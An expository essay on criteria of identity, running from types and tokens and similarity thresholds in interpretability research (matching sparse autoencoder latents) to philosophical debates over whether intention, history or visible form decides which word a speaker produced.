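# When two model outputs, tokens or internal features count as the same unit

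## What it means to count units and call two of them the same

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by calculating which piece is likely to come next. Companies and universities train these models on very large collections of text instead of writing their rules by hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the rules a trained model follows from the numbers inside it.

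Explanations of language models refer to external parts, such as a word or an answer, and internal ones, such as a pattern of numbers that appears whenever the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. To report that a model gave the same answer twice, or that two models contain the same pattern, a researcher needs a rule for when two parts count as the same. Philosophers have discussed such rules since 1884, when Gottlob Frege asked what makes one number the same as another, and much of their vocabulary is useful here.

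### Types, occurrences and counts

The sentence "the cat saw the dog" has five words if "the" is counted twice and four if it is counted once. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce named the difference in 1906. His example was a printed page, which has about twenty "the"s on it, although English has only one word "the". He called the general item a type and each particular instance a token. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that both counts are correct because they are of different things.

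Engineers use "token" differently, to mean a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, with its own number in a model's fixed vocabulary. "Occurrence" is therefore the safer name for one particular appearance of a word. In strict usage, philosophers also distinguish occurrences from Peirce's tokens. The sentence "the cat saw the dog" is itself a type, and it contains two occurrences of "the" no matter how many copies are printed. *On Occurrences of Types in Types* holds that these occurrences are distinct because of their relative positions in the sentence. In a single printed copy, the number of occurrences of "the" equals the number of Peirce's tokens of it.

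A count also depends on the kind of thing being counted. Someone who takes two flights in a year is one person but two passengers in the airline's statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* uses this case to introduce the view that identity itself is relative to a kind. Even if one rejects that view, it is useful to specify the kind before deciding whether two things are the same. For example, two replies from a model can be the same answer but different sentences.

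### Individuation, identification and tracking

Individuation is what makes something one unit, distinct from others. Identification is how someone finds out which unit they are dealing with. A fingerprint identifies a suspect, but it does not make her the person she is. Carrara and De Florio (2018), in *Identity Criteria*, distinguish what it is for *a* to be identical to *b* from how we can know that it is. Frege had already allowed for this distinction when he wanted a criterion that covers every case, "even if it is not always in our power to apply this criterion".

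Tracking means following one unit through change. A philosopher is asking about tracking when they ask whether the man in the photograph is the boy who once lived next door, as is a researcher who asks whether a pattern found in a model last month survived further training.

The usual form of an answer is a criterion of identity. For things of a kind K it reads:

$$\text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both } K\text{s, then } x = y \text{ if and only if } R(x, y)$$

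Everything depends on the relation R that fills the last place. For sets, R is having the same members. Frege's best-known example concerns the directions of lines: the direction of line *a* is the direction of line *b* if and only if *a* and *b* are parallel. Here the criterion is for directions, while R holds between lines. Philosophers call this a two-level criterion, and it suits words well, because we can say when two occurrences belong to one word type by stating a relation between the occurrences. (Which relation is in dispute: spelling, history and the speaker's intention all have defenders.)

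Two-level criteria can lead to an infinite regress. Carrara and De Florio give the example of the proposal that material objects are identical if they occupy the same place at all times. Someone can then ask what makes two places the same, and so on, unless the explanation stops at items whose identity we take for granted.

Like identity, R must be reflexive (everything is the same as itself), symmetric (if *x* is the same as *y*, then *y* is the same as *x*) and transitive (if *x* is the same as *y* and *y* is the same as *z*, then *x* is the same as *z*). Having the same spelling meets all three conditions, and so does being parallel, if we count a line as parallel to itself. Similarity is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive.

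### Why a similarity threshold fails

The failure matters because interpretability researchers often compare parts of a model by similarity. The objects in question are usually vectors, which are lists of numbers that one can picture as arrows. The standard measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths, so the measure depends only on their directions. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at a right angle.

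A rule might count two arrows in a plane as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. If arrows A, B and C point at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, then A matches B and B matches C, because each pair is 40 degrees apart and has a similarity of about 0.77. But A and C are 80 degrees apart, with a similarity of about 0.17, so they don't match. The rule therefore can't define identity, which requires A to be the same as C if both are the same as B. A stricter cut-off has the same problem, because enough small angles between neighbouring arrows still add up to a large one.

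Many attractive criteria share this defect. "Looks the same colour as" is one, because a row of paint samples can have neighbours that nobody can tell apart but ends that look different. De Clercq and Horsten (2005), in *Closer*, build on work by the philosopher Timothy Williamson to compare ways of repairing such a relation. We can add matches until all objects connected by a chain of matches form one group, remove matches until only mutually matching groups remain, or do some of each. Their example has five objects and six matching pairs: *ac*, *ad*, *bc*, *bd*, *cd* and *de*. Only adding matches puts all five objects in one group and changes four of the original judgements. Only removing matches changes at least three. Adding *ab* and removing *de* changes just two, and groups *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* together with *e* by itself.

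Every repair for the three arrows takes one change, so we can't choose between them by counting changes. If we add the missing link, A and C become the same even though they are nearly at right angles. If we cut a link instead, we have to group B with either A or C, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

Thresholds can still be useful. If a model's vectors fall into tight, well-separated clusters, the threshold rule sorts them without contradiction. De Clercq and Horsten say much the same of everyday criteria, which are as good as ordinary circumstances require. But choosing a threshold doesn't establish that a model's vectors form such clusters, which has to be measured.

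Tracking has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* describes a series of possible bicycles in which each has slightly different parts from the one before, and the last shares no parts with the first. Each change seems too small to make a different bicycle. Similarly, a direction in a model that turns by 40 degrees in each of two rounds of training passes the 0.7 test after each round, but fails it when we compare the final direction with the original.

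### Inside a language model

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into model tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each one in a table. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every item in its vocabulary (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). The scores become probabilities for the next model token. The software running the model picks a model token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

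The vector that runs through the layers at each position is the residual stream. Layers change it by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attn stands for a group of attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, then adds a blend of the information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a table of learned numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second table. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators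 of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head can bring information about "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and an MLP can then combine the two into a representation of the bridge itself.

An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that the network computes at a given place for a given input. A neuron is a single entry in such a list, usually one inside an MLP. Because the layers only add to the residual stream, its final value can be written as a sum with one term for each head and each MLP. This makes heads and MLPs natural units, and the architecture fixes their locations and boundaries, so researchers don't have to discover them.

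Neurons also have fixed addresses, and researchers once hoped that each would stand for one recognisable thing. Most do not, and many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 50 randomly chosen neurons with 50 directions that an algorithm had found in the model's activations. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than the directions. The researchers also looked up the best-matching neuron for each of a random set of directions and found almost no resemblance in content, so the directions were not just copies of individual neurons.

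### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The dimension of a vector is the number of entries in it. A feature, for present purposes, is a property of the input to which the network assigns a direction, although *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four different objects that go by the name. In the simple model that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) set out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the activation vector is a sum of feature directions $w_i$, each multiplied by the strength $f_i$ of its feature:

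$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

A space of *m* dimensions can contain at most *m* directions at right angles to one another. If *d* is larger than *m*, some directions must overlap, and measuring one feature along its direction also picks up a little of the others. Shi and colleagues call this interference.

Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Suppose two features have strengths that are never negative, and a single number stores the first strength minus the second. A positive value signals the first feature and a negative value the second, so the number is misleading only when both are present. Shi and colleagues report that, as the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder misses at least half of the variation in each.

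Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. Two features at right angles in a two-dimensional space need no superposition, but if they lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each of the two neurons responds to both features.

If the hypothesis is roughly right, a researcher should be able to recover the directions by looking for a large set of vectors of which only a few are in use at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two halves as

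$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder on the left turns an activation vector *x* into a list *f*, usually much longer than *x*. The function σ keeps the entries of *f* from going below zero and makes most of them exactly zero. The decoder on the right rebuilds an approximation of *x* from the few entries that remain. Training adjusts the tables *W* and the offsets *b* to make the following loss small over a great deal of text:

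$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \, S(f(x))$$

The first term measures how far the copy is from the original. The second, S, grows as the list becomes less sparse, and the number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Some versions add a third term to revive entries that no longer activate on any input.

Each entry in the list *f* is a latent. It has an activation, which varies with the input, and a decoder direction, the fixed vector that it adds to the copy when it is active. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, because the loss depends on how accurate the copy is and how few latents are active, not on what the latents mean or how the rest of the model uses the vector being copied.

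Two SAEs trained on the same model produce two lists of latents, and comparing the lists requires a rule for when a latent in one is the same as a latent in the other. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on the small language model GPT-2. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller one. They classed the latent as new if that similarity was below 0.7. For SAEs on another model, Gemma 2, they set the threshold at 0.4, so a latent with a highest similarity of 0.5 would count as new on GPT-2 but not on Gemma 2. They chose both thresholds after exploratory tests.

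Leask and colleagues then joined matching latents into connected groups and swapped whole groups between the SAEs. Grouping makes the matching relation transitive by adding links. Two latents of the smaller SAE with decoder directions at 0 and 80 degrees end up in the same group if the larger SAE has a latent at 40 degrees. This is a sensible procedure for swapping parts, and the paper presents the matching threshold as a heuristic. But as a criterion of identity, it would merge two nearly perpendicular directions into one feature. It also ignores the encoders, although two latents with the same decoder direction can be active on different texts.

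### Interventions, and what depends on sameness

Comparing vectors shows what two parts look like. To find out what a part does, researchers use an intervention: they change an internal value and observe the effect on the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the size of the effect as

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

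Here *x* is the input, *z* the internal value under test and *m* some measurement of the output, such as the probability of a particular next token. The first term comes from an ordinary run, in which *z* takes its natural value $z_1$. For the second, the experimenter runs the model on the same input but forces *z* to be $z_2$. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.8 in the ordinary run and 0.3 in the second, the effect is 0.5. The replacement value can be zero, an average over many inputs, or a value from a different input, and this choice can affect the result. *z* can belong to a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction. The formula applies equally to all of them, so it can't be used to decide which is the right unit.

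Without a criterion of sameness, nobody can check a claim that a feature recurs, disappears or causes something. Suppose that a company retrains a model to make it more honest, fits a new SAE, and no longer finds the latent that it had labelled "deception". The feature may be gone, its direction may have changed too much to meet the similarity cut-off, or the new SAE may have split it among several latents. To tell these cases apart, the company has to say what would have counted as finding the feature again. Causal claims that extend beyond one experiment also need a criterion, because the effect of switching off a latent in one model is evidence about a second model only if the second contains the same feature. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) provides a criterion for whole explanations. It defines when two interpretations of a network are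 equivalent, then proves how far similarity between internal representations can serve as evidence of that equivalence.

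## The view that a speaker's intention decides which word was produced

The American philosopher David Kaplan argued in *Words* (1990) that an utterance continues a word because its speaker intends to repeat that word. He rejected the obvious criterion, that two occurrences belong to the same word when they are spelled the same.

Kaplan came to the subject through a puzzle about names. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, yet someone can believe that Hesperus is Hesperus without believing that Hesperus is Phosphorus. He suspected that the words explain the difference, since the first belief involves one name twice and the second involves two names. To develop the idea, he had to explain what makes two utterances count as utterances of the same name.

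### Words as common currency

On what Kaplan calls the orthographic conception, a word is a string of letters, and anything with the right shape is an instance of it. This wrongly counts the Canadian "colour" and the American "color" as different words. It also counts "racket" as one word, although the noise and the thing a tennis player holds are different words with the same spelling. The tennis word can also be spelled "racquet", and the orthographic conception counts that spelling as a separate word.

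Kaplan's alternative is the common currency conception. Somebody coins a word and passes it on by speaking or writing. Other people remember it and pass it on in turn, and its sound and spelling can change, much as a person changes with age. On this view, "racket" the noise and "racket" the sports gear are different words because they have different histories, even though they are now spelled the same.

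Kaplan rejects the definition of a word as a spelling plus a meaning. He imagines a Babylonian who sees Venus one evening, takes it for a new star, and names it "Phosphorus" in honour of the star that people see in the morning. For a while there are two names with the same spelling, sound and bearer, because there have been two acts of naming.

The difficult part of such a history is what happens inside each speaker. If someone hands you a coin and you keep it in your pocket, there is a definite answer to whether you later give away the same coin. But a word is stored in memory, which Kaplan treats as a black box. One utterance goes in, another comes out, and something must make the second an utterance of the same word.

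Kaplan imagines an experimenter who says a name and pays a subject to wait for a count of five and repeat it. A subject with a squeaky voice or a hearing defect may produce a sound quite unlike the original, but we would still agree that he is repeating the name as best he can. A mischievous subject ignores the experimenter and recites names from a list of his own. Even if his sounds happen to match the experimenter's, he has not repeated the experimenter's names. Kaplan concludes that listeners use resemblance, along with accent and context, only as a clue to what the speaker intended, and that the intention "decides the matter".

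A generating intention is an intention to produce one particular word. Suppose someone in a noisy sports shop says "What a racket!" Bystanders may not be able to tell whether she is admiring the equipment or complaining about the music. For Kaplan, there is still a fact about which word she produced, and it depends on her intention, which the bystanders can only infer.

### Two claims in one

*Holding words accountable* (Gasparri 2025) states the view that a sound or mark is an instance of a word just in case it originates from the intention to produce that word. On this view, the intention is both necessary and sufficient. Nobody produces "racket" without intending to produce it, and if you intend to produce "racket", whatever comes out of your mouth is "racket".

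In *On Words* (2011), Hawthorne and Lepore agree with Kaplan that form does not individuate words, but deny that a speaker's intention is enough to decide which word was produced. They describe an injured man who tries to give his name and telephone number but can only grunt. If intention were sufficient, he would have given both.

Kaplan (2011) accepted the correction in *Words on Words*. The injured man cannot speak, so he has said nothing, and neither has a dental patient whose mouth is numb with Novocain. Kaplan's revised position sets a low threshold, that the person be able to speak or write at all, judged by something close to their own standards. Once someone meets it, their intention alone settles which words they have used. The philosopher Philippa Foot once sent him a note in nearly illegible handwriting. He insists that she wrote English words and knew which ones, although Hawthorne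 and Lepore's requirement that a performance meet local standards would seem to rule most of them out.

*Words on Words* also explains what Kaplan meant by "repeat". Hawthorne and Lepore took him to require that speakers have in mind an earlier utterance they intend to repeat, which nobody does when saying "the". Kaplan replied that he had never meant this. He meant that we hear a word, store it in a mental lexicon (a speaker's memory for words) and later draw on the stored entry.

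*What it takes to make a word (token)*, a paper in the journal *Synthese*, discusses the philosopher Herman Cappelen's charge that this view is circular. If a sound is the word "racket" because the speaker intended to produce the word "racket", the explanation already assumes that we know what it is to produce that word. The stored entry may also help here, since Kaplan could answer that the speaker intends to use a particular entry in memory. It is an entry for "racket" because of the utterance from which the speaker learned the word, and that utterance has its own history, which goes back to whoever coined the word. But this answer depends heavily on the step from intention to entry, which sometimes fails.

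### Slips of the tongue

A tennis player wants to mention her tennis racket but says "tennis bat". In *Just Words*, Stojnić (2021) uses this slip to argue against both halves of Kaplan's view. Her argument relies on a model of speech production that psychologists have developed since the 1970s.

In this model, a speaker first forms a message, a thought not yet in words. In the next stage, lexical selection, the concept of a racket activates the entry for "racket" in the mental lexicon. The activation spreads to related concepts and their entries, including "bat", and the most active entry is selected. At this stage the entry supplies the word's meaning and grammar but not its sound. Later stages work out the parts of the word, put its sounds in order, and turn them into instructions for the tongue and lips.

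Much of the evidence for separate stages comes from slips of the tongue. Bencini (2025), in *Speech Errors in Language Production*, describes a speaker who meant "they must be too tight for you" and said "you must be too tight for them". The pronouns changed places, but "they" also became "them", the correct form for its new position. The exchange must have happened before the speaker settled the word's form, or the result would have been "too tight for they". But when someone says "par cark" for "car park", the words are in the right order and only their first sounds have moved, so the error came later.

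Psychologists can produce slips of the tongue in the laboratory, so the evidence isn't limited to slips collected from everyday conversation, whose reliability some researchers doubt. In one method, participants silently read a series of word pairs such as "dog bone" and "dust ball", then have to say "barn door" quickly. Some say "darn bore" instead. Models of speech production differ on whether one stage must finish before the next begins, but Stojnić's argument requires only a selection step that can pick the wrong word.

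In the tennis player's case, selection picked "bat", and every later stage processed "bat" correctly. She intended "racket" but did not produce it, so intending a word is not sufficient for producing it. She produced "bat" without intending to, so the intention is not necessary either. Stojnić compares her to someone who reaches for a racket but picks up a bat by accident, and so is holding a bat.

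A defender of Kaplan could insist that the tennis player did say "racket", but pronounced it extremely badly. Kaplan makes a similar claim in *Words on Words* about the Reverend Spooner, who supposedly told a congregation that God is "a shoving leopard". Kaplan holds that the words Spooner was saying were "a loving shepherd". Stojnić can agree, because Spooner probably selected the right words and then mixed up their sounds, as in "par cark". In the tennis case, nothing after the selection stage involved "racket", so the player did not attempt the word and mispronounce it. Kaplan also suggests that we find out whether people are speaking words by asking what they would say about their own performance. The tennis player, once she noticed, would say that she had said "bat".

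Another defence is that the player must have had a second, more direct intention to produce "bat". Stojnić finds this implausible, because "bat" was produced because it was more active than the word she was aiming for, regardless of what she intended. A hidden intention would also make the view much less appealing, since Kaplan wants speakers to have authority over which words they used, and the player would sincerely deny having any such intention.

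Kaplan (1990) mentions speakers who are astonished to find that they have said "Eleanor" when they meant "Harriett", but sets such slips aside as exotic. He says that the wrong word came out, which concedes that the speaker produced a different word from the one intended. These slips are also not very unusual. Levelt (1993) cites a study that found 86 errors of word selection in 200,000 words of speech, or about one in every 2,300 words. Someone who talks at 150 words a minute would make one about every 15 minutes.

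*Words on Psycholinguistics* (2016) extends the objection to any account on which speakers must intend each specific word. In the model that Bock (1996) describes, the speaker intends to communicate a message, and the choice of words comes afterwards. Levelt adds that speakers cannot trace how they retrieve a word. This is weaker evidence than the slips, because an intention need not be a conscious decision. Vocal tics are harder to reconcile with such accounts. Some people involuntarily utter whole words that they know, and *What it takes to make a word (token)* counts these as words that nobody intended.

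### The cunning citizen

*Words Without Intentions* (Miller, 2025) uses a case with no speech error, mainly to challenge the claim that intention is necessary. In an imaginary society, citizens speak one language and priests another, and nobody may speak both. A citizen secretly learns the priests' language, disguises himself as a priest and robs a monastery. While escaping through dark underground passages, he gets lost and meets a stranger, who could be a priest or a citizen.

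By chance, one sound is a one-word question in both languages. Priests use it to ask where the library entrance is, and citizens use it to ask the way to the chapel. Both places are near the entrance to the passages, so either answer will help him, and he makes the sound.

Miller argues that the speaker has uttered a word, since the stranger will hear one whichever language they speak. But he did not specifically intend either the priests' word or the citizens' word. If producing a word required intending to produce that very word, he would have produced neither.

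Miller argues that it would be irrational for the speaker to intend both, because it is dangerous for him to speak both languages. The danger may lie only in someone finding out, so Miller changes the example. The sound is now an order that means "bring me only a glass of champagne" in one language and "bring me only a glass of water" in the other, and nobody can rationally ask for both. Miller also uses a controversial principle from the philosopher Michael Bratman, that anyone who intends each of two things is rationally required to intend them together.

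This answer seems to fail. Wanting both drinks is incoherent, but intending to make a sound that is a word in each language is not, and the citizen's plan depends on the sound being a word in both. Miller adds that philosophers usually assume that an utterance belongs to only one word. Puns challenge this assumption. *What it takes to make a word (token)* points out that when the comedian George Carlin called atheism a "non-prophet organization", he plausibly produced "prophet" and "profit" at once. *Words on Words* also accepts that a pun can be a performance of two words at once.

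Alternatively, the citizen may have uttered no word, and the stranger only assumes that he did. Miller objects that the same might then be true of ordinary communication, including Miller's own paper. That doesn't follow, because the writer of a paper normally intends particular words. A better objection is that the citizen means to speak and does so competently. Kaplan allowed in 1990 that someone who has merged two words in memory may be saying nothing when they use the result, but the citizen keeps his two words separate in memory. It also doesn't help to claim that he utters a word but no specific one, which Miller compares to an object being red without being any particular shade of red.

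Miller has a good answer to the suggestion that the speaker utters a third, ambiguous word. He points out that it is unclear which language such a word would belong to, and that people could then create new words just by intending to be ambiguous.

The last proposal is that the speaker intends to produce the citizens' word if the stranger is a citizen and the priests' word if the stranger is a priest. Miller replies that this conditional intention would pick out yet another word. A defender could say instead that the stranger's caste determines which of the two words the speaker produced, but then the speaker's intention no longer decides this by itself.

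The case is therefore less damaging than the slips, since a defender of the intention view can still say that the citizen intends both words. It is also a problem for some of Kaplan's opponents. Miller admits that if shape settled which word someone had uttered, the citizen would have uttered both, and anyone who says "I tied the bow" would have uttered every word with the same form as "bow". Miller thinks the citizen produced one particular word, but does not say which.

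### What the view still explains

If the wind makes a noise that sounds like "word", nobody seems to have said anything. The same goes for pebbles that the tide arranges in the shape of "help". (Cappelen disagrees about some accidental inscriptions.) Kaplan's view offers a simple explanation, since the wind and the tide have no intentions.

However, the wind and the tide also lack everything else that might matter, such as a memory of the word or a connection to the people who coined it and passed it on. Stojnić and *What it takes to make a word (token)* both accept that the wind produces no words, yet both deny that producing a word requires a generating intention. These examples support the idea that a word has to come from a suitable source, but they don't show that the source must be an intention.

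*Words on Kripke's Puzzle*, by Tarnowski and Głowacki, is the fullest recent defence of Kaplan. It keeps his claim that intention is necessary but does not defend his claim that it is sufficient. It also replaces the intention to repeat a word with the intention to use that very word. In their example, Akira and Botan are Japanese teachers at an American university who have trouble telling the English "r" and "l" apart. Akira knows that "lector" and "rector" are different words, so when he calls himself a "rector", he has mispronounced "lector". Botan believes that the two are a single word with several meanings. Tarnowski and Głowacki hold that even when Botan happens to say "lector" correctly, he has produced no definite word, because the word he has in mind does not exist.

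They argue that Kaplan's original theory cannot distinguish the two men, since each is repeating a word he has heard. This is a little unfair to Kaplan, whose remarks about merged words seem to cover Botan. But the example does show that judging by sound alone would miss the confusion, because the man who has confused the words is the one who gets the sound right.

Cappelen's main argument against the necessity of intentions is that people have to recognise words to communicate but have no access to one another's intentions, so intentions cannot individuate words. Tarnowski and Głowacki also reply to this argument, saying that it confuses identity with identification. A listener can identify a word by its sound even if the sound is not what makes it that word.

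The reply works against Cappelen, but it doesn't address the tennis player example. Tarnowski and Głowacki discuss a parent who says that a five-year-old has "a very rich dictionary", meaning vocabulary. They sensibly warn against concluding that the parent has a strange belief about a book, whether the parent slipped or was confused about the word. Intentions clearly matter for working out what people mean and believe. But a friend who hears "tennis bat" and hands over the racket has understood what the player meant, and can still tease her about the word she used.

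Philosophers who reject the generating intention as the criterion disagree about what should replace it. Stojnić appeals to the lexical entry the speaker selected and its history, and *What it takes to make a word (token)* appeals to the speaker's tacit knowledge of the word. Gasparri argues that accounts based on retrieval from the lexicon also have counterexamples, and appeals instead to the plan the speaker follows in producing the sound. None of these can be identified from the sound alone, but they concern a process that researchers can study from outside, as they already do with slips, without first settling what the speaker meant.

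## Whether the visible form of an output can settle what it is

Suppose a wave runs up a beach and leaves marks in the sand that look exactly like "Nice day today". If Kaplan is right that a producer's intention decides which word they have produced, there are no words on the beach, because nobody wrote any. Cappelen argued in *Intentions in words* (1999) against making words depend on intentions. His argument, which Stojnić restates but rejects, is that people can use an accidental inscription just as they would an intended one. A passer-by could photograph the marks and send the picture to a friend, who would read it as easily as a handwritten note, so it seems odd to say that only the note contains words.

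Cappelen gives intentions a role. In a passage quoted in Tasker (2017), *The Foundations of Public Language*, he says that words depend on conventions, and that people keep conventions going by speaking and writing on purpose. It doesn't follow that each individual word needs its own intention. Cappelen describes two kinds of convention. One groups sounds or shapes with certain properties together as the same sign. The other connects these groups, so that a spoken "cat" and a written "cat" count as the same sign. Tasker adds that conventions of the second kind also have to connect shapes such as "A" and "a", which have no useful description in common.

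Anyone who knows the conventions can apply the criterion of visible form without knowing what the producer meant, or even whether there was a producer.

### Spellings, sounds and homonyms

Form is appealing partly because people are very good at recognising words. Tasker compares this to sorting marbles. If Anne sorts 100 marbles into ten sets and mixes them up, and Brian then recovers the same ten sets, he must be relying on features he can see. Listeners recover words from speech about as reliably, so each word would seem to have a distinctive sound.

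Tasker replies that listeners also rely on grammar, background knowledge and guesswork. *On Words*, by Hawthorne and Lepore, cites a 1957 experiment by Ladefoged and Broadbent that supports this. Listeners heard some speech and then a word that could pass for "bit", "bet", "bat" or "but". When the experimenters altered the frequencies of the earlier speech so that it seemed to come from a different person, listeners identified the final word differently. So a word's sound alone doesn't determine which word people hear.

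Cappelen can deal with variant spellings. According to the Oxford English Dictionary, "colour" has had twenty spellings, and two are still in use. A convention can connect them all, but then they belong to one word because people treat them that way, no matter how different they look. Miller's *On the Individuation of Words* gives a similar example from speech. The Great Vowel Shift changed how English speakers pronounced their long vowels, but it didn't give them a new set of words. Requiring only that two forms be "sufficiently similar" doesn't help much, because nobody has said how similar is sufficient, and it brings back the problem with similarity thresholds.

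Homonyms are harder, because if form alone decides, the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money are the same word. Cappelen could accept this and say that "bank" is one sign with two meanings. Hawthorne and Lepore agree that people sometimes use "word" in this way, as when they say that the word "color" has five letters.

Linguists have evidence that one spelling can be more than one word. "He opened the window and went through it" is a normal sentence, although "window" refers to the pane and "it" to the opening. "He put some money in a bank and then swam to one" works only as a joke. This suggests that "window" is one word with related meanings and "bank" is two words. The history of "bank" supports this, since one "bank" comes from Old Norse and the other from Old French. But history isn't decisive, because linguists usually treat the "right" that is opposite to left and the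 "right" that means correct as two words, although they have a common origin.

### The tolerance principle

Some attempts at a word go so badly that it is unclear whether the speaker has produced it. For these cases, Hawthorne and Lepore propose a principle of tolerance, which says that a performance counts as a performance of a word only if it meets the relevant community's standards for that word. They compare words to songs. Someone can sing "Hey Jude" badly and still be singing it, but someone who confuses it with "Let It Be" and sings that song's words and tune has not performed "Hey Jude". Similarly, a person who tries to copy the word "dog" and writes "god" has failed to write "dog".

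The standards vary between communities. In another century or country, "god" might be an acceptable spelling of the word we spell "dog". Whether a performance meets the standards therefore depends on its relation to a community as well as on its shape. The relevant community need not be the nearest one, since an American at an Oxford college can still pronounce "schedule" the American way.

Hawthorne and Lepore's Tolerance principle requires a performance to meet a word's standards to count as a use of that word, but meeting them isn't sufficient. A clearly spoken "bank" meets the standards for both the word for a riverside and the word for a financial institution, so the principle can't determine which one the speaker used. Hawthorne and Lepore think that once a performance meets the standards, the intention to use a word will normally succeed. An observer can therefore use the principle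 to rule words out, but may still need to know what the speaker intended in order to choose between the words that remain.

They also argue against Cappelen that even a perfect match in form isn't enough to make two words the same. Imagine two communities that have never had contact. One has a word pronounced "moan" and the other has a different word pronounced "mean". Over the centuries, the second community's pronunciation drifts until "mean" sounds exactly like "moan", but it is still the same word it always was. If the match in sound made it the first community's word, the original "mean" would have been that word too, because identity is transitive. But we began with two different words.

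Cappelen could reply that a form belongs to a word only under the conventions of a particular community. This seems to be his best answer, and it fits his emphasis on conventions. But an observer would then have to know which community an inscription belongs to, and may not be able to tell from the inscription alone. Stojnić mentions that "dog" also means dog in Mbabaram, an Australian language, by coincidence. A slip of paper with only "dog" on it could be in English or Mbabaram.

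Kaplan thinks the tolerance principle is too strict. In *Words on Words* he imagines a traveller whose dialect has changed so much that his hosts can't understand him. The traveller fails to meet their standards, but he is surely saying words. Hawthorne and Lepore can answer that the relevant standards are those of his home community. This is less convincing for Philippa Foot's nearly illegible handwriting, because no community wrote as she did. If her own standards are enough, the principle is not very different from Kaplan's revised view.

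### Doubts that there is a full criterion

Hawthorne and Lepore doubt that anyone will find a complete and informative rule for when two performances are of the same word. The rule that two lines have the same direction when they are parallel works well because we can understand what parallel lines are without already having the idea of a direction. But the relations proposed for words, such as intending to use the same word again, tend to mention words. Hawthorne and Lepore admit they have no proof that a better rule is impossible.

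They also give an example in which no answer seems right. Travellers from two isolated communities learn the word "happy" from a third community and take it home. One community comes to say "harpy" and the other "hapry", and the meanings drift apart too. The third community will naturally say both are using its word. But when speakers of "harpy" and "hapry" meet, they will say they are using different words, and learning the history probably won't change their minds. Each new word is connected to "happy", but the two are not connected to each other in the same way, so this kind of connection, like similarity, isn't transitive.

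Hawthorne and Lepore consider two responses. A "sloppy realist" holds that words exist, but that many questions about whether two of them are the same have no answer, or none that we can discover. An "atheist" about words holds that there are no words, only performances connected in various ways. Hawthorne and Lepore don't choose between these. Stojnić thinks neither is necessary, because a community that settles on a new meaning has created a new word. Even if Hawthorne and Lepore's pessimism is justified, it does little to undermine ordinary judgements, since they accept that people can usually tell words apart within their own community, and the difficult questions mostly concern distant times and places.

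### How we tell and what makes it so

Stojnić argues that having the right form is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a particular word, since a speaker can mangle a word and still have said it, and a sneeze can sound exactly like "word". She thinks even a grunt can be a terrible pronunciation of "dog", whereas Kaplan conceded that grunts are not words. Her exception is a speaker so incapacitated that they did nothing at all, like someone who tries to raise an arm and finds it paralysed.

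She accuses defenders of tolerance of confusing how we find out which word someone used with what makes it that word. Suppose someone writes "the noise effected my performance". They may have misspelled "affected", written "effected" by a slip, or believed that "effect" means to influence. Local standards help a reader choose between these explanations, but the correct one was true before anyone read the sentence and would remain true even if every reader guessed wrong.

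This is a good objection to tolerance if the only reason for the principle is that listeners couldn't otherwise recognise words. It is weaker against Cappelen, because a convention can make a visible feature decisive. Tasker gives the example of traffic lights, whose appearance serves only to tell drivers what to do. A light that turns red because of a wiring fault is still a red light. If words are like traffic lights, the feature we recognise a word by also makes it that word, so Cappelen hasn't confused how we recognise a word with what makes it that word.

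Other conventions also require the right origin. A perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery, even if people can spend it easily. Stojnić in effect treats words like banknotes, while Cappelen treats them like traffic lights. Anyone who objects to Cappelen that recognising a word is different from its being that word is assuming that words are like banknotes, which is what he and Stojnić disagree about.

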